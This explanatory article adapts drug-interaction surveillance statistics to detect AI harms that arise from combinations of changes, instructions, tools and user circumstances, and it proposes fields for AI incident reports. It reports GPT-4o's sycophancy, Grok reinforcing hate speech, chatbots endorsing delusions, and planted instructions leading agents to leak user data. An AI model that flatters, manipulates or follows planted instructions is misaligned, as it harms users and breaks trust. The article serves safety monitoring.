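# Detecting AI harms that arise only from combinations: methods from drug interaction surveillance

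## How drug safety monitoring finds harm in reports

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale, to find harms that pre-approval trials missed. Part of it concerns drug interactions, in which two medicines taken together have an effect that their separate effects do not predict. Similarly, an AI product may cause harm only when a certain model version, feature and kind of user come together, and the people responsible for noticing the harm may have little evidence except complaints. Drug safety agencies have worked with this kind of evidence for more than half a century, and statisticians have developed methods for searching it, first for single drugs and later for pairs.

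In both drug safety and AI, an exposure is anything present when a harm occurred that might have contributed to it, such as a drug or a product feature. The outcome is the harmful event.

### What trials miss

Before a regulator approves a drug, its maker tests it on far fewer volunteers than the number of patients who will later take it. These studies generally have no more than 3,000 participants, according to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 people who take it. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of containing even one case, and one case would prove little because liver failure has other causes. The company would have to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

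Trials are even worse at detecting harms from drug combinations. A trial sets out to establish what one drug does, so its organisers usually exclude patients who take several, as Noguchi, Tachi and Teramachi (2019) point out in *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems*. Even if a trial admitted these patients and 1% of its 3,000 participants took a particular second drug, only 30 people would be taking both. A harm that affected one in 100 people on both drugs, a rate European drug labels class as "common", would have only a 26% chance of appearing in the trial. Companies also can't test every pair separately, because there are too many. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) counts 4,525 active substances in the agency's public database of suspected reactions, which makes more than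 ten million possible pairs.

Drug interactions account for an estimated 6% to 30% of adverse drug reactions, according to a 1998 estimate cited by Norén, Sundberg and colleagues (2007) in *A statistical methodology for drug–drug interaction surveillance*. That range is too wide to plan with, but even 6% is a lot of patients.

### Reports without a denominator

Most of what agencies learn about rare harms after approval starts with spontaneous reports, which are reports of suspected harm that patients, health professionals or companies send in. These reports don't include a count of everyone who took the drug. The form has fields for the patient, the drug or drugs, the doses and dates, what happened and who is reporting. Staff code the outcome in a fixed medical vocabulary, usually MedDRA, so that analysts can count reports from different places together. The reporter must mark at least one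 drug as suspect, can list others as merely present, and can name a set of drugs as having interacted. Reporters often blame just one drug even when two contributed to the harm, so Norén and colleagues count every report that lists both drugs, whatever the reporter suspected.

The reports end up in a few large databases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long kept the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which it is now merging with its other reporting systems into a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. The World Health Organization's drug monitoring programme, which began in 1968, pools reports from over 160 countries in a database called VigiBase, according to the resource profile *VigiBase* (2026). The European Union has EudraVigilance. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) counts 42.4 million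 reports in VigiBase and 26.3 million in FAERS at the end of 2025.

After removing duplicates, Panajotovikj and Mestres found that VigiBase and FAERS shared about 11 million reports. EudraVigilance's 31.2 million reports cover only 17.9 million cases because it counts follow-up reports on the same patient separately. The databases also differ in who files the reports. Consumers file 53% of those in FAERS, while physicians file 71% of those in Japan's national database.

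These databases all lack a denominator, the number of people who took the drug, whether or not it harmed them. Twenty reports of liver failure would be alarming if 2,000 people had taken a drug and perhaps unremarkable if 20 million had, but the reports don't show how many did. Nobody knows how many cases went unreported either. FDA therefore warns users of its public dashboard that they cannot use it to estimate how often a reaction occurs. It adds that the reports are medically unconfirmed and that a suspected drug may not have caused the reaction. Caster, Norén and Edwards (2014), in *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports*, proposed a way to use such reports to set limits on a risk in some circumstances, but observed that in practice people used the reports to detect harms, not to measure them.

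### One drug, one outcome, one table

An expert can read a few hundred reports. For larger numbers, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* recommends using summary statistics to identify groups of reports worth reading. The standard approach is disproportionality analysis, which checks whether an outcome makes up a larger share of the reports on one exposure than of the other reports. Because this method only compares reports with each other, it doesn't require knowing how many people were exposed.

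Take an invented database of 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 are on the drug of interest.

| | Name the outcome | Do not name it | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on the drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Other reports | 500 | 98,500 | 99,000 |
| Total | 520 | 99,480 | 100,000 |

The outcome appears in 2% of the reports on the drug and in about 0.505% of the others. Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

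PRR = (20 / 1,000) ÷ (500 / 99,000) = 3.96

A close relative, the reporting odds ratio or ROR, uses odds instead of shares. It divides the reports that name the outcome by those that do not, in each row, and then compares the rows:

ROR = (20 / 980) ÷ (500 / 98,500) = 4.02

The two measures are nearly equal because the outcome is rare in both rows. When an outcome appears in a large share of a drug's reports, the odds ratio is much higher than the other measure.

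The missing denominator cancels out of the odds. Suppose *N* people take the drug, each with a risk *p* of the outcome and a risk *q* of some other harm, and someone reports each harm with probability *r*. The database then receives about *N × p × r* reports of the outcome and *N × q × r* reports of other harms. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of *p / q*, which depend on neither the number of users nor the reporting rate. If doctors reported harms from this drug only half as often, the table would show about 10 reports of the outcome out of 500, and the share would still be 2%.

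Dividing by the same odds for the other drugs gives the ROR. If *q* is the same for this drug as for the rest, the ROR equals the ratio of the two risks of the outcome, which is what a study with a proper denominator would have measured. Norén and colleagues base their method for drug pairs on similar reasoning and state its assumptions openly. A drug that causes many other harms has a large *q*, which lowers its ROR for this outcome. *r* cancels only if people report this outcome with this drug about as readily as their reporting habits for each would predict, which is no longer true after a burst of publicity about the pair. The comparison group is also people who took other drugs and came to harm, so an ROR of 4 does not compare the drug's users with healthy people who took nothing.

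A third way of reading the table starts from an expected count. Across the whole database 520 of 100,000 reports, or 0.52%, name the outcome. If the drug had no special connection with it, its 1,000 reports should contain about 5.2 that do:

Expected count = 1,000 × 520 / 100,000 = 5.2

The observed count is 20, which is 3.85 times the expected count. This ratio is a little lower than the PRR because the overall share includes the drug's own reports.

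Ratios like these behave badly when the numbers are small. Imagine a second drug with only ten reports in the same database, one of which names the outcome. Its expected count is 0.052, so a single report, possibly a coincidence, gives a ratio of 19 and puts this drug far above the one with 20 cases. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls estimates that rest on few cases towards "no effect". A simple version adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count before dividing. Taking the logarithm to base 2 then gives a measure called the information component, or IC:

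IC = log₂((20 + 0.5) / (5.2 + 0.5)) = 1.85

An IC of 0 means that the outcome appears as often as expected, and each additional unit represents a doubling. Shrinkage lowers the first drug's IC only slightly from its unadjusted value of 1.94, but it lowers the second drug's from 4.27 to 1.44, which ranks the second drug below the first.

Norén and colleagues, who use the same constant for drug pairs, say that disproportionality analysis offers no objective basis for choosing 0.5 or any other value. They chose 0.5 because in the WHO database it was just strong enough to stop groups of fewer than three reports from standing out. This is consistent with the statistical model behind this kind of shrinkage. With two reports, the lower end of the 95% interval is a ratio of about 0.8 even if the expected count is practically zero, which is still compatible with no effect. With three reports, it can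 reach about 1.7. They add that a database very different from WHO's might need another value, and a collection of AI incident reports could well be such a database.

### From a high ratio to a signal

A signal is a statistical or clinical hint of a possible new harm that deserves investigation. The thresholds for a signal are conventional. One common rule requires at least three reports, a PRR above 2 and a chi-square above 4; Noguchi and colleagues give these thresholds as part of a test for drug pairs. Chi-square measures how far the table departs from one in which drug and outcome are unrelated, relative to the variation expected by chance. With their small-sample correction, the invented drug has a chi-square of 39.9 and easily passes. Panajotovikj and Mestres instead require at least five reports and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR entirely above 1. The invented drug's interval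 runs from about 2.5 to 6.2, so it passes this rule too.

Passing does not show that the drug caused the outcome. Chance alone would produce a chi-square above 4 in slightly under one table in twenty, and a database contains a great many tables. Even when chance is an unlikely explanation, the table cannot separate the drug's effect from that of the illness it was prescribed for, or from a habit of reporting that outcome with that drug. Norén and colleagues consider report collections suitable for generating hypotheses but not for testing them.

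In 2025 the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals from routine screening of EudraVigilance and from other sources such as the scientific literature. That year the EU's drug safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, of which the agency had validated 33 and member states 27. Of the 60, 26 led to a change in the product information for doctors and patients, and the committee decided that routine monitoring was enough for 12. Most of the rest were still under assessment at the end of the year. Most potential signals therefore lead to no action, and the statistics mainly help experts choose which reports to read first.

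### Terfenadine and ketoconazole

The methods described so far deal with one drug at a time. The most often discussed pair is terfenadine, a non-drowsy allergy drug from the 1980s, and ketoconazole, which treats fungal infections.

The 2026 review *Beyond Body Weight* explains why terfenadine was dangerous when taken with ketoconazole. Terfenadine blocks hERG, a channel that heart cells need to recover electrically between beats. In most patients this did no harm, because the enzyme CYP3A4 converted nearly all of the drug into another substance, fexofenadine, before it could reach the heart. Ketoconazole inhibits that enzyme, so in patients who took both drugs, unconverted terfenadine built up in the blood and could cause torsades de pointes, a dangerous rapid heart rhythm. Some of these patients died suddenly. A trial of terfenadine alone was unlikely to reveal this danger, because the drug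 is almost harmless when the enzyme works.

Physicians at the National Naval Medical Center in Bethesda, Maryland, described the first recognised case in the autumn of 1989, according to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*. Later case reports pointed to high blood levels of terfenadine from interactions, liver disease or overdose, and clinical researchers then tested that explanation, according to *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect*. The FDA eventually asked the manufacturer to withdraw terfenadine, partly because the agency had by then approved fexofenadine, the harmless product the body converts terfenadine into, and terfenadine left the market in 1998.

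VigiBase contained five reports of ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood, that listed both drugs. The counts that Norén and colleagues give allow a fuller table:

| Drugs on the report | All reports | Ventricular fibrillation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 27 | 5 | 18.5% |
| Terfenadine only | 6,056 | 58 | 0.96% |
| Ketoconazole only | 5,044 | 6 | 0.12% |
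| Neither | about 3.2 million | 3,626 | 0.11% |

("Only" here means without the other drug of the pair; a report may list further medicines.)

Screened on its own, terfenadine has a PRR of about 9 for ventricular fibrillation, which is a clear signal. Ketoconazole has a PRR of about 1.9, just under the usual threshold, and it is that high only because five of its 11 cases also involved terfenadine. Without those cases, ventricular fibrillation is reported about as often with ketoconazole as in the rest of the database. Someone screening one drug at a time would have concluded that terfenadine was dangerous and ketoconazole was not, and would have had no reason to warn against taking them together. The warning matters because, as Norén and colleagues observe, a drug whose harm comes from an interaction can sometimes stay on sale with advice about what to avoid.

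Of the 27 reports that listed both terfenadine and ketoconazole, five named ventricular fibrillation. The rate in reports on terfenadine without ketoconazole would predict about a quarter of a case. Noguchi and colleagues report that an extension of the IC to two drugs and one outcome gave the combination a score of 2.40, with a lower 95% limit of 1.08. Each point on this scale is a doubling, so the score means about 5.3 times as many reports as the separate pairwise associations predict, and the lower limit means just over twice as many. Any such score depends on a rule for predicting the combined effect of two drugs that do not interact, and a later measure called Omega uses a different rule.

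Doctors had already found the interaction between terfenadine and ketoconazole from individual patients when statisticians used it to test these methods. In 2007, Norén and colleagues wrote that they knew of no early warning about a drug interaction from any of the earlier statistical methods.

### Proposals to do the same for AI

Peter Embi, a medical informatics researcher, coined the word "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for monitoring algorithms in healthcare. In 2024, Balendran and colleagues developed the comparison with drug safety and called for adopting five of its practices: continued evaluation after approval, case reports, standard vocabularies, assessment of causes, and publication of known harms.

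Balendran and colleagues' plan for case reports is the most concrete of their five practices. Patients, clinicians, hospitals, operators, researchers, regulators and developers could all report an "adverse AI-system reaction". The report would include the system's version, the hardware and software, how the data was processed, the sequence of events, the working environment, and any other system that influenced the model's decision. That last item corresponds to the list of other drugs on a medical report, and without it nobody could search for combinations later. Hospitals already have automatic logs, but Balendran and colleagues argue that these can lack the clinical context of an error and be hard to interpret. To find the cause, investigators would try to reproduce the error and then remove or change one component at a time. The five practices do not include a statistical search of the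 accumulated reports.

A second proposal came from a group that California's governor had asked for advice on AI policy. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) devote a chapter to adverse event reporting for general-purpose AI models, not just medical ones. They favour a system run by a government agency, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. The agency would pass reports to whichever regulators have authority over the harm in question. They expect this to alert regulators to harms that nobody had thought to list in advance. They also warn that agencies need staff to investigate, and that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as it has been for vaccine reactions. They present reporting as a complement to randomised trials and large studies.

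Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it after periodic review, because useful reports have sometimes gone unnoticed in systems elsewhere that accepted everything. This is sensible for an agency with few staff, but it limits disproportionality analysis, which needs reports of other outcomes for comparison. If the invented database had accepted only the outcome of interest, it would contain 20 reports on the drug and 500 on all other drugs, and no one could tell whether 20 was disproportionately many. The voluntary half of the Californian scheme could supply the comparison reports, provided that users may report any kind of harm and the agency keeps reports that look unimportant.

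## AI failures traced to combinations of changes or conditions

Searching AI incident reports for combinations is worthwhile only if combinations cause harm in AI products. Most of the evidence that they do comes from postmortems, the accounts companies publish after a failure. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published one in which they attribute harm to a combination of changes.

### Training changes that each looked beneficial

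On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late on 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

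OpenAI usually tests many small training adjustments independently, combines them into one model and evaluates that model before launch. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The company's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

The proposed mechanism involves reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, the developer scores them using several reward signals, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

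In an invented example, the primary signal scores a flattering reply 3 points below a frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's score by 1.2 points. With any one change, the flattering reply still trails by 1.8 points, and with any two it trails by 0.6. With all three it leads by 0.6, and training starts to reward flattery. Someone who tested the changes one at a time, or even in pairs, would find a model that still tended to give frank replies.

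The thumbs data might have caused the sycophancy alone, without the other changes. It is the only new reward signal OpenAI identifies, and the company doesn't explain how the memory or fresher-data changes would have weakened the primary one. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy among its pre-launch checks, so a change that "looked beneficial" by itself had passed tests that could have missed the problem.

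Two other accounts also suggest a single cause. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that staff who examined the update traced the problem to one cause, which was that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. It also reports that the version OpenAI restored was itself sycophantic, which suggests that the problem began before this set of changes.

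There is better evidence that memory can contribute. *PersistBench* (2026) gave five models the same 200 queries with and without stored memories of the user. The models gave sycophantic answers about 30% of the time on average without memories, and substantially more often with them. The 30% may be too high, because the AI judge could see the memories even when the model could not. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of real context from 38 people and found that memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in over-agreement, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These experiments make memory a plausible contributor, but neither also varied the training rewards. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

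OpenAI tested the combined model before launch with automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on trials by experts and an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the model, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had even opened a discussion channel about the model's sycophancy, but the company based its decision on the usage figures. The failure therefore came partly from measuring the wrong outcome.

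### Instructions and idle sessions in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant, which many people run from a command line. In March and April 2026 its users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Dates in effect | When it did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Whenever a user kept the default |
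| Caching bug | 26 March to 10 April | After a session had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | "In combination with other prompt changes" |

The instruction to write less was a line in the system prompt, the text a developer puts before every conversation. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the line internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did (ablation), using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line.

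This is good evidence that the line did harm, but weaker evidence that it needed the other prompt changes to do it. Suppose the full prompt without the line scores 100 on the evaluation:

| Invented scores | Other prompt changes absent | Other prompt changes present |
|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 100 | 100 |
| With the line | not published | 97 |

Removing the line from the full prompt compares only the two scores in the right-hand column. If the missing score were also 97, the line would be just as harmful without the other changes and there would be no interaction, whereas a score of 100 would mean that the entire loss depended on the combination. The earlier internal tests can't supply the missing score because they used different evaluations, which may have been unable to detect the loss.

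The caching bug is a clearer case. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic meant to clear that reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. A coding mistake made Claude Code clear it on every later turn instead, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Sessions that were never idle that long were unaffected, and correct code would have cleared an idle session's old reasoning only once. We therefore know from how the program worked, without needing statistics, that the repeated loss required both the faulty code and the idle hour.

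Anthropic had also made an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning. This suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff who tested the public version missed it. An internal experiment with message queuing made the bug harder to reproduce too, and finding the cause took more than a week. If a change like the one to the display protected 80% of affected sessions, a search that ignored it would detect only one-fifth of the bug's full effect.

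Anthropic had lowered the effort setting to shorten long waits, and that change alone made the assistant seem less intelligent to users. By Anthropic's dates, the lower setting overlapped with the caching bug for about 12 days, so someone who resumed an old session during that period could have been affected by both. The two problems interacted only if together they did more or less damage than their separate effects predict, and Anthropic doesn't report whether they did. Anthropic added the instruction to write less after fixing the other two problems, so it can't have interacted with either.

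In user complaints, overlapping faults look much like interacting ones. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the product and which features they relied on. It also describes Stella Laurenzo's outside audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first. Either the lower effort setting or the lost reasoning could produce such a shift.

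Anthropic had dealt with a similar problem in August and September 2025, when three infrastructure bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware. One of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The company said the resulting mix of reports "didn't point to any single cause".

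Developers also use "combination" for faults that merely add up. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that his team investigated complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and found no single large fault. They blamed a combination of gradual shifts in behaviour and smaller problems. One problem was a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Another was the loss of accuracy each time Codex summarised a long session to free up space. Nothing in his account suggests that either problem made the other worse.

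### Instructions, inputs and tools

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted offensive replies on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the Grok team then tested the chatbot's instructions by removing parts of them, and singled out three. One told Grok to match the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to the team's statement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, this led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. The same instruction would have been harmless in a polite thread. Another instruction, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, could have caused trouble in any thread.

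The same instruction would have been harmless in a polite thread. Another instruction, not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, could have caused trouble in any thread.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes how an AI assistant can leak private data when three conditions combine. The assistant has access to the data, reads content from untrusted sources and can send information out. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions that someone has planted in a web page or an email, so an assistant with all three abilities may follow planted instructions to send out the user's data. Removing any one ability prevents this kind of leak, because the assistant then has nothing private to reveal, no planted instructions to follow or no way to send the data. Willison lists 17 reported cases in products from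 companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The companies fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way the data was sent out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. An assistant should have no more than two of the three properties within a session, and one that needs all three should work under supervision. Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against other kinds of failure. The rule also allows an assistant to switch pairs partway through a session if the switch breaks the path to a leak, so a list of the features someone used that day would not show whether the dangerous combination had occurred.

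A search limited to pairs would find only a weak signal of this harm, which requires all three properties. If each property is present in 20% of sessions, independently of the others, any given pair is present in 4% and all three in 0.8%, so only one in five sessions with a given pair is at risk. Users can also create the combination themselves by connecting tools from different suppliers, much as a patient may get two drugs from two doctors, and perhaps no supplier has tested the tools together.

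### Long conversations and distressed users

The nearest AI equivalent to a drug that is dangerous only for certain patients is a product feature that is dangerous only for certain users. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The danger arises when a conversation is long and the user is distressed, because the safeguards usually work in short conversations and aren't needed in long ones about topics such as cooking.

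Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of interaction in simulations. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, they had an AI model play users with one of five psychological vulnerabilities and one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or help with a risky action. They ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and a second model rated how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. The gap in ratings between vulnerabilities depended on the user's aim (p < 0.001 for the interaction), whereas it would have been about the same for every aim if vulnerability and aim had contributed separately. For example, simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally drew little concerning behaviour, except when they sought dependence on the chatbot or help with risky actions.

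Ratings also rose as conversations went on, and they rose faster for simulated users with mania or psychosis than for the others. Ratings were significantly lower for psychologically healthy simulated users with the same six aims. But the researchers had told the simulated users to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

The harm can also depend on which model is used. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) tested six models in matched simulated conversations, in which the user was either distressed or equally distressed and also delusional. The models recognised distress about equally often in both cases, but some were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct delusional users towards help. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were almost unaffected, while three smaller open models endorsed delusional content in 53% to 61% of their replies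 to delusional users. A warning about delusional users and chatbots in general would therefore be too broad, just as a warning about terfenadine would have been if it had not mentioned ketoconazole.

Evidence from real use is thinner. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found signs of severe user vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations. Disempowerment, roughly the surrender of one's judgement to the AI, was more common where vulnerability was more severe. This is a correlation, and vulnerable people may also bring riskier questions. The rarity of severe vulnerability helps explain why a small A/B test can miss such harms. A test with 10,000 conversations would include about 33 with a severely vulnerable user, and if one in 20 of those ran long, the test would contain only one or two long conversations with such a user.

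By October 2025, OpenAI was describing its updated model as more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) covers requests that look harmless on their own but not alongside an earlier conversation. For these, ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes on serious safety concerns. In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so this could mean, for example, a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

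### What combined, and how well anyone has shown it

The cases differ in what came together and in the grounds for blaming the combination:

| What combined | Case | Grounds for blaming the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Several training changes | GPT-4o update | OpenAI's early assessment |
| Several instructions | Claude Code's limit on length | Removing the line from the full prompt |
| Product code and the state of a session | Claude Code's caching bug | How the program worked |
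| Instructions and input | Grok's replies on X | Removing instructions |
| Product features and input | Data leaks from assistants | The leak fails if one condition is missing |
| Length of conversation and user's circumstances | ChatGPT's safeguards | OpenAI's experience, and simulations of other users and models |

A developer has records of its own training changes, instructions and code, and can test them in different combinations. It often knows much less about a user's state of mind or the outside tools a user has connected. User reports are likely to add most when a failure involves one of these, although they also gave early warning of the failures in GPT-4o and Claude Code.

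Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published the separate and combined measurements that would prove a statistical interaction. For GPT-4o, OpenAI would need to measure sycophancy in eight versions of the model, one for each combination of the three named changes, from none to all three. Each version would need its own training run, and ten changes would require 1,024 versions. Anthropic's missing measurement would have taken much less computing, because changing a prompt requires no training.

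OpenAI did publish separate measurements for a more trivial problem, its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses. OpenAI traced the increase to one reward signal that favoured goblin metaphors. It also found that mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions.

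## What an AI incident report must record

A statistical search can find a combination only if the reports list both of its parts. If reporters had left ketoconazole out of the 27 VigiBase cases involving terfenadine and ketoconazole, those cases would have looked like any other terfenadine cases. Whoever monitors an AI product therefore has to decide, before any harm occurs, what a report will contain. Months afterwards, a user is unlikely to remember which features were on, and the company may no longer have a record.

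### How a drug report lists what the patient took

Companies and regulators exchange drug reports in an electronic format called E2B(R3). The guide to filling it in comes from ICH (2013), the international body through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards. The drug section repeats, so a patient who took five medicines has five entries. Each entry gives the product name as the reporter wrote it, the most precise standard identifier available, and every active substance if the product contains several. It also has a code for the drug's role:

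| Code | Role | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspect | The reporter suspects that the drug contributed to the reaction |
| 2 | Concomitant | The patient was taking the drug at the time, but the reporter does not suspect it |
| 3 | Interacting | The reporter suspects that the drug interacted with something else |
| 4 | Not administered | The patient never received the drug, for example because a pharmacist dispensed the wrong one |

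Suppose a patient who takes terfenadine, ketoconazole and a vitamin tablet develops ventricular fibrillation. A doctor who knows about the interaction would mark the first two as interacting and the vitamin as concomitant, and would enter two MedDRA terms in the reaction section, one for ventricular fibrillation and one for a drug interaction. A doctor in 1988, who could not have known about the interaction, might have marked terfenadine as suspect and ketoconazole as concomitant. A search like Norén and colleagues' could use either report because it ignores these roles. Concomitant entries are therefore essential to finding interactions that nobody suspects yet.

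Under ICH guidelines, the list excludes drugs that doctors gave to treat the reaction, since they came after the harm and could not have caused it. It also excludes unsuspected medicines that the patient had already stopped taking, which go in the medical history.

Food and alcohol fit the format less well. If a doctor suspects that grapefruit juice interacted with a drug, the coder marks the drug as interacting and adds a reaction term for a food interaction, but doesn't list the juice in the drug section. A doctor who doesn't suspect the juice has no obvious reason to mention it. This matters for AI because one half of a harmful combination is often something outside the product, such as the user's state of mind.

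### Eight fields for an AI report

An AI report could follow the same plan, with one entry for each exposure and a role for each entry. The model's name alone would tell an analyst little. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that the capabilities of frontier systems depend on context, prompting, connected tools and interactions with other systems. The failures that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have traced to combinations suggest these fields:

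| Field | What to record | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact model that answered, and the one the user chose if that was different | Product |
| System prompt version | An identifier for the exact text, including instructions from a business that built its own app on the model | Product or app builder |
| Features on | Each feature and each experiment the user was part of, marked on, off or unknown | Product |
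| Tools connected | Each tool, its supplier and version, and the order in which the assistant used them | Product or app builder |
| Conversation length | Number of turns, total time and longest idle gap | Product |
| User's circumstances | Age band, language, aim, and any relevant condition such as distress | User |
| Outcome | What the system did, and what harm followed | User describes it, trained staff code it |
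| Other exposures not suspected | Everything else in effect at the time | Product |

The reporter would mark any exposure they suspected, or thought had interacted with another, and the rest would count as concomitant.

Past failures justify some of the finer detail in the table. Claude Code's caching bug occurred only after an idle hour, which a count of turns would not show. The danger of a data leak depends on which abilities an assistant had in the same stretch of work, which a list of connected tools doesn't show. If a product switches between models automatically, a user who chose one model may have received an answer from another. ICH's rule for dispensing errors suits that case well, because it has the report list the intended drug as not administered and the dispensed drug as suspect.

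The last field is the easiest to neglect. Users who complained that Claude Code had become forgetful would not have thought to mention how it displayed the model's reasoning, yet that setting could suppress the bug. Software can record such settings with almost no effort, whereas a doctor has to ask the patient about every tablet. ICH's exclusions also apply. If a user switched to another model after the failure, the report should not list the second model as an exposure.

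An incident report needs separate codes for the AI's behaviour and the resulting harm, because the same behaviour can lead to different harms. A chatbot that endorses a delusion might cause one user to stop taking medication and have no effect on another. A company can fix the behaviour, while a regulator cares mostly about the harm. MedDRA could supply terms for medical harms, but there is no comparable shared vocabulary for AI behaviours. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) names the lack of a common taxonomy as one reason existing databases yield few usable conclusions.

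### How finely to code a product that changes weekly

Detailed codes split the evidence into small groups. Suppose a product has a new build every week, and one pair of features normally gets one report of a certain outcome a week. After half a year there are 26 reports, but only one per build. If a fault in just two of those builds adds ten reports in total, the pooled count for the half-year is 36 instead of the usual 26, a ratio of 1.4 that few people would investigate. The two faulty builds have 12 reports instead of the usual two, a ratio of 6.

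An incident report should contain the most precise code available, because an analyst can merge detailed codes later but cannot split broad ones. In drug safety, an analyst can move up from a branded product to its active substance, or from MedDRA's lowest-level terms to broader groups, and try the search at several levels. Running more searches makes a high score by chance more likely.

An outcome can also be defined too precisely. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of suicides by teenagers in which a language model assisted. A search for only these cases would find few full matches and many partial ones, such as adults who died in similar circumstances or teenagers who survived an attempt. The paper treats a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the definition is too narrow.

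If a product changes weekly, it is often better to group incident reports by component than by release. ICH sets a precedent by requiring a separate line for each substance in a combination pill. If only three of a release's 40 components are new, reports on the other 37 can keep accumulating across releases. The company would keep a register linking each build number to its model, system prompt, features and tools, so the report would need only the build number and the user's own settings. The date is a poor substitute for the build number. While OpenAI was testing and releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update, two people who complained on the same day could have been using different versions.

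The register has to last at least as long as complaints keep arriving. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends that lawmakers specify which data frontier AI developers must preserve. Old system prompts and feature settings would be sensible to include.

### Who fills in what

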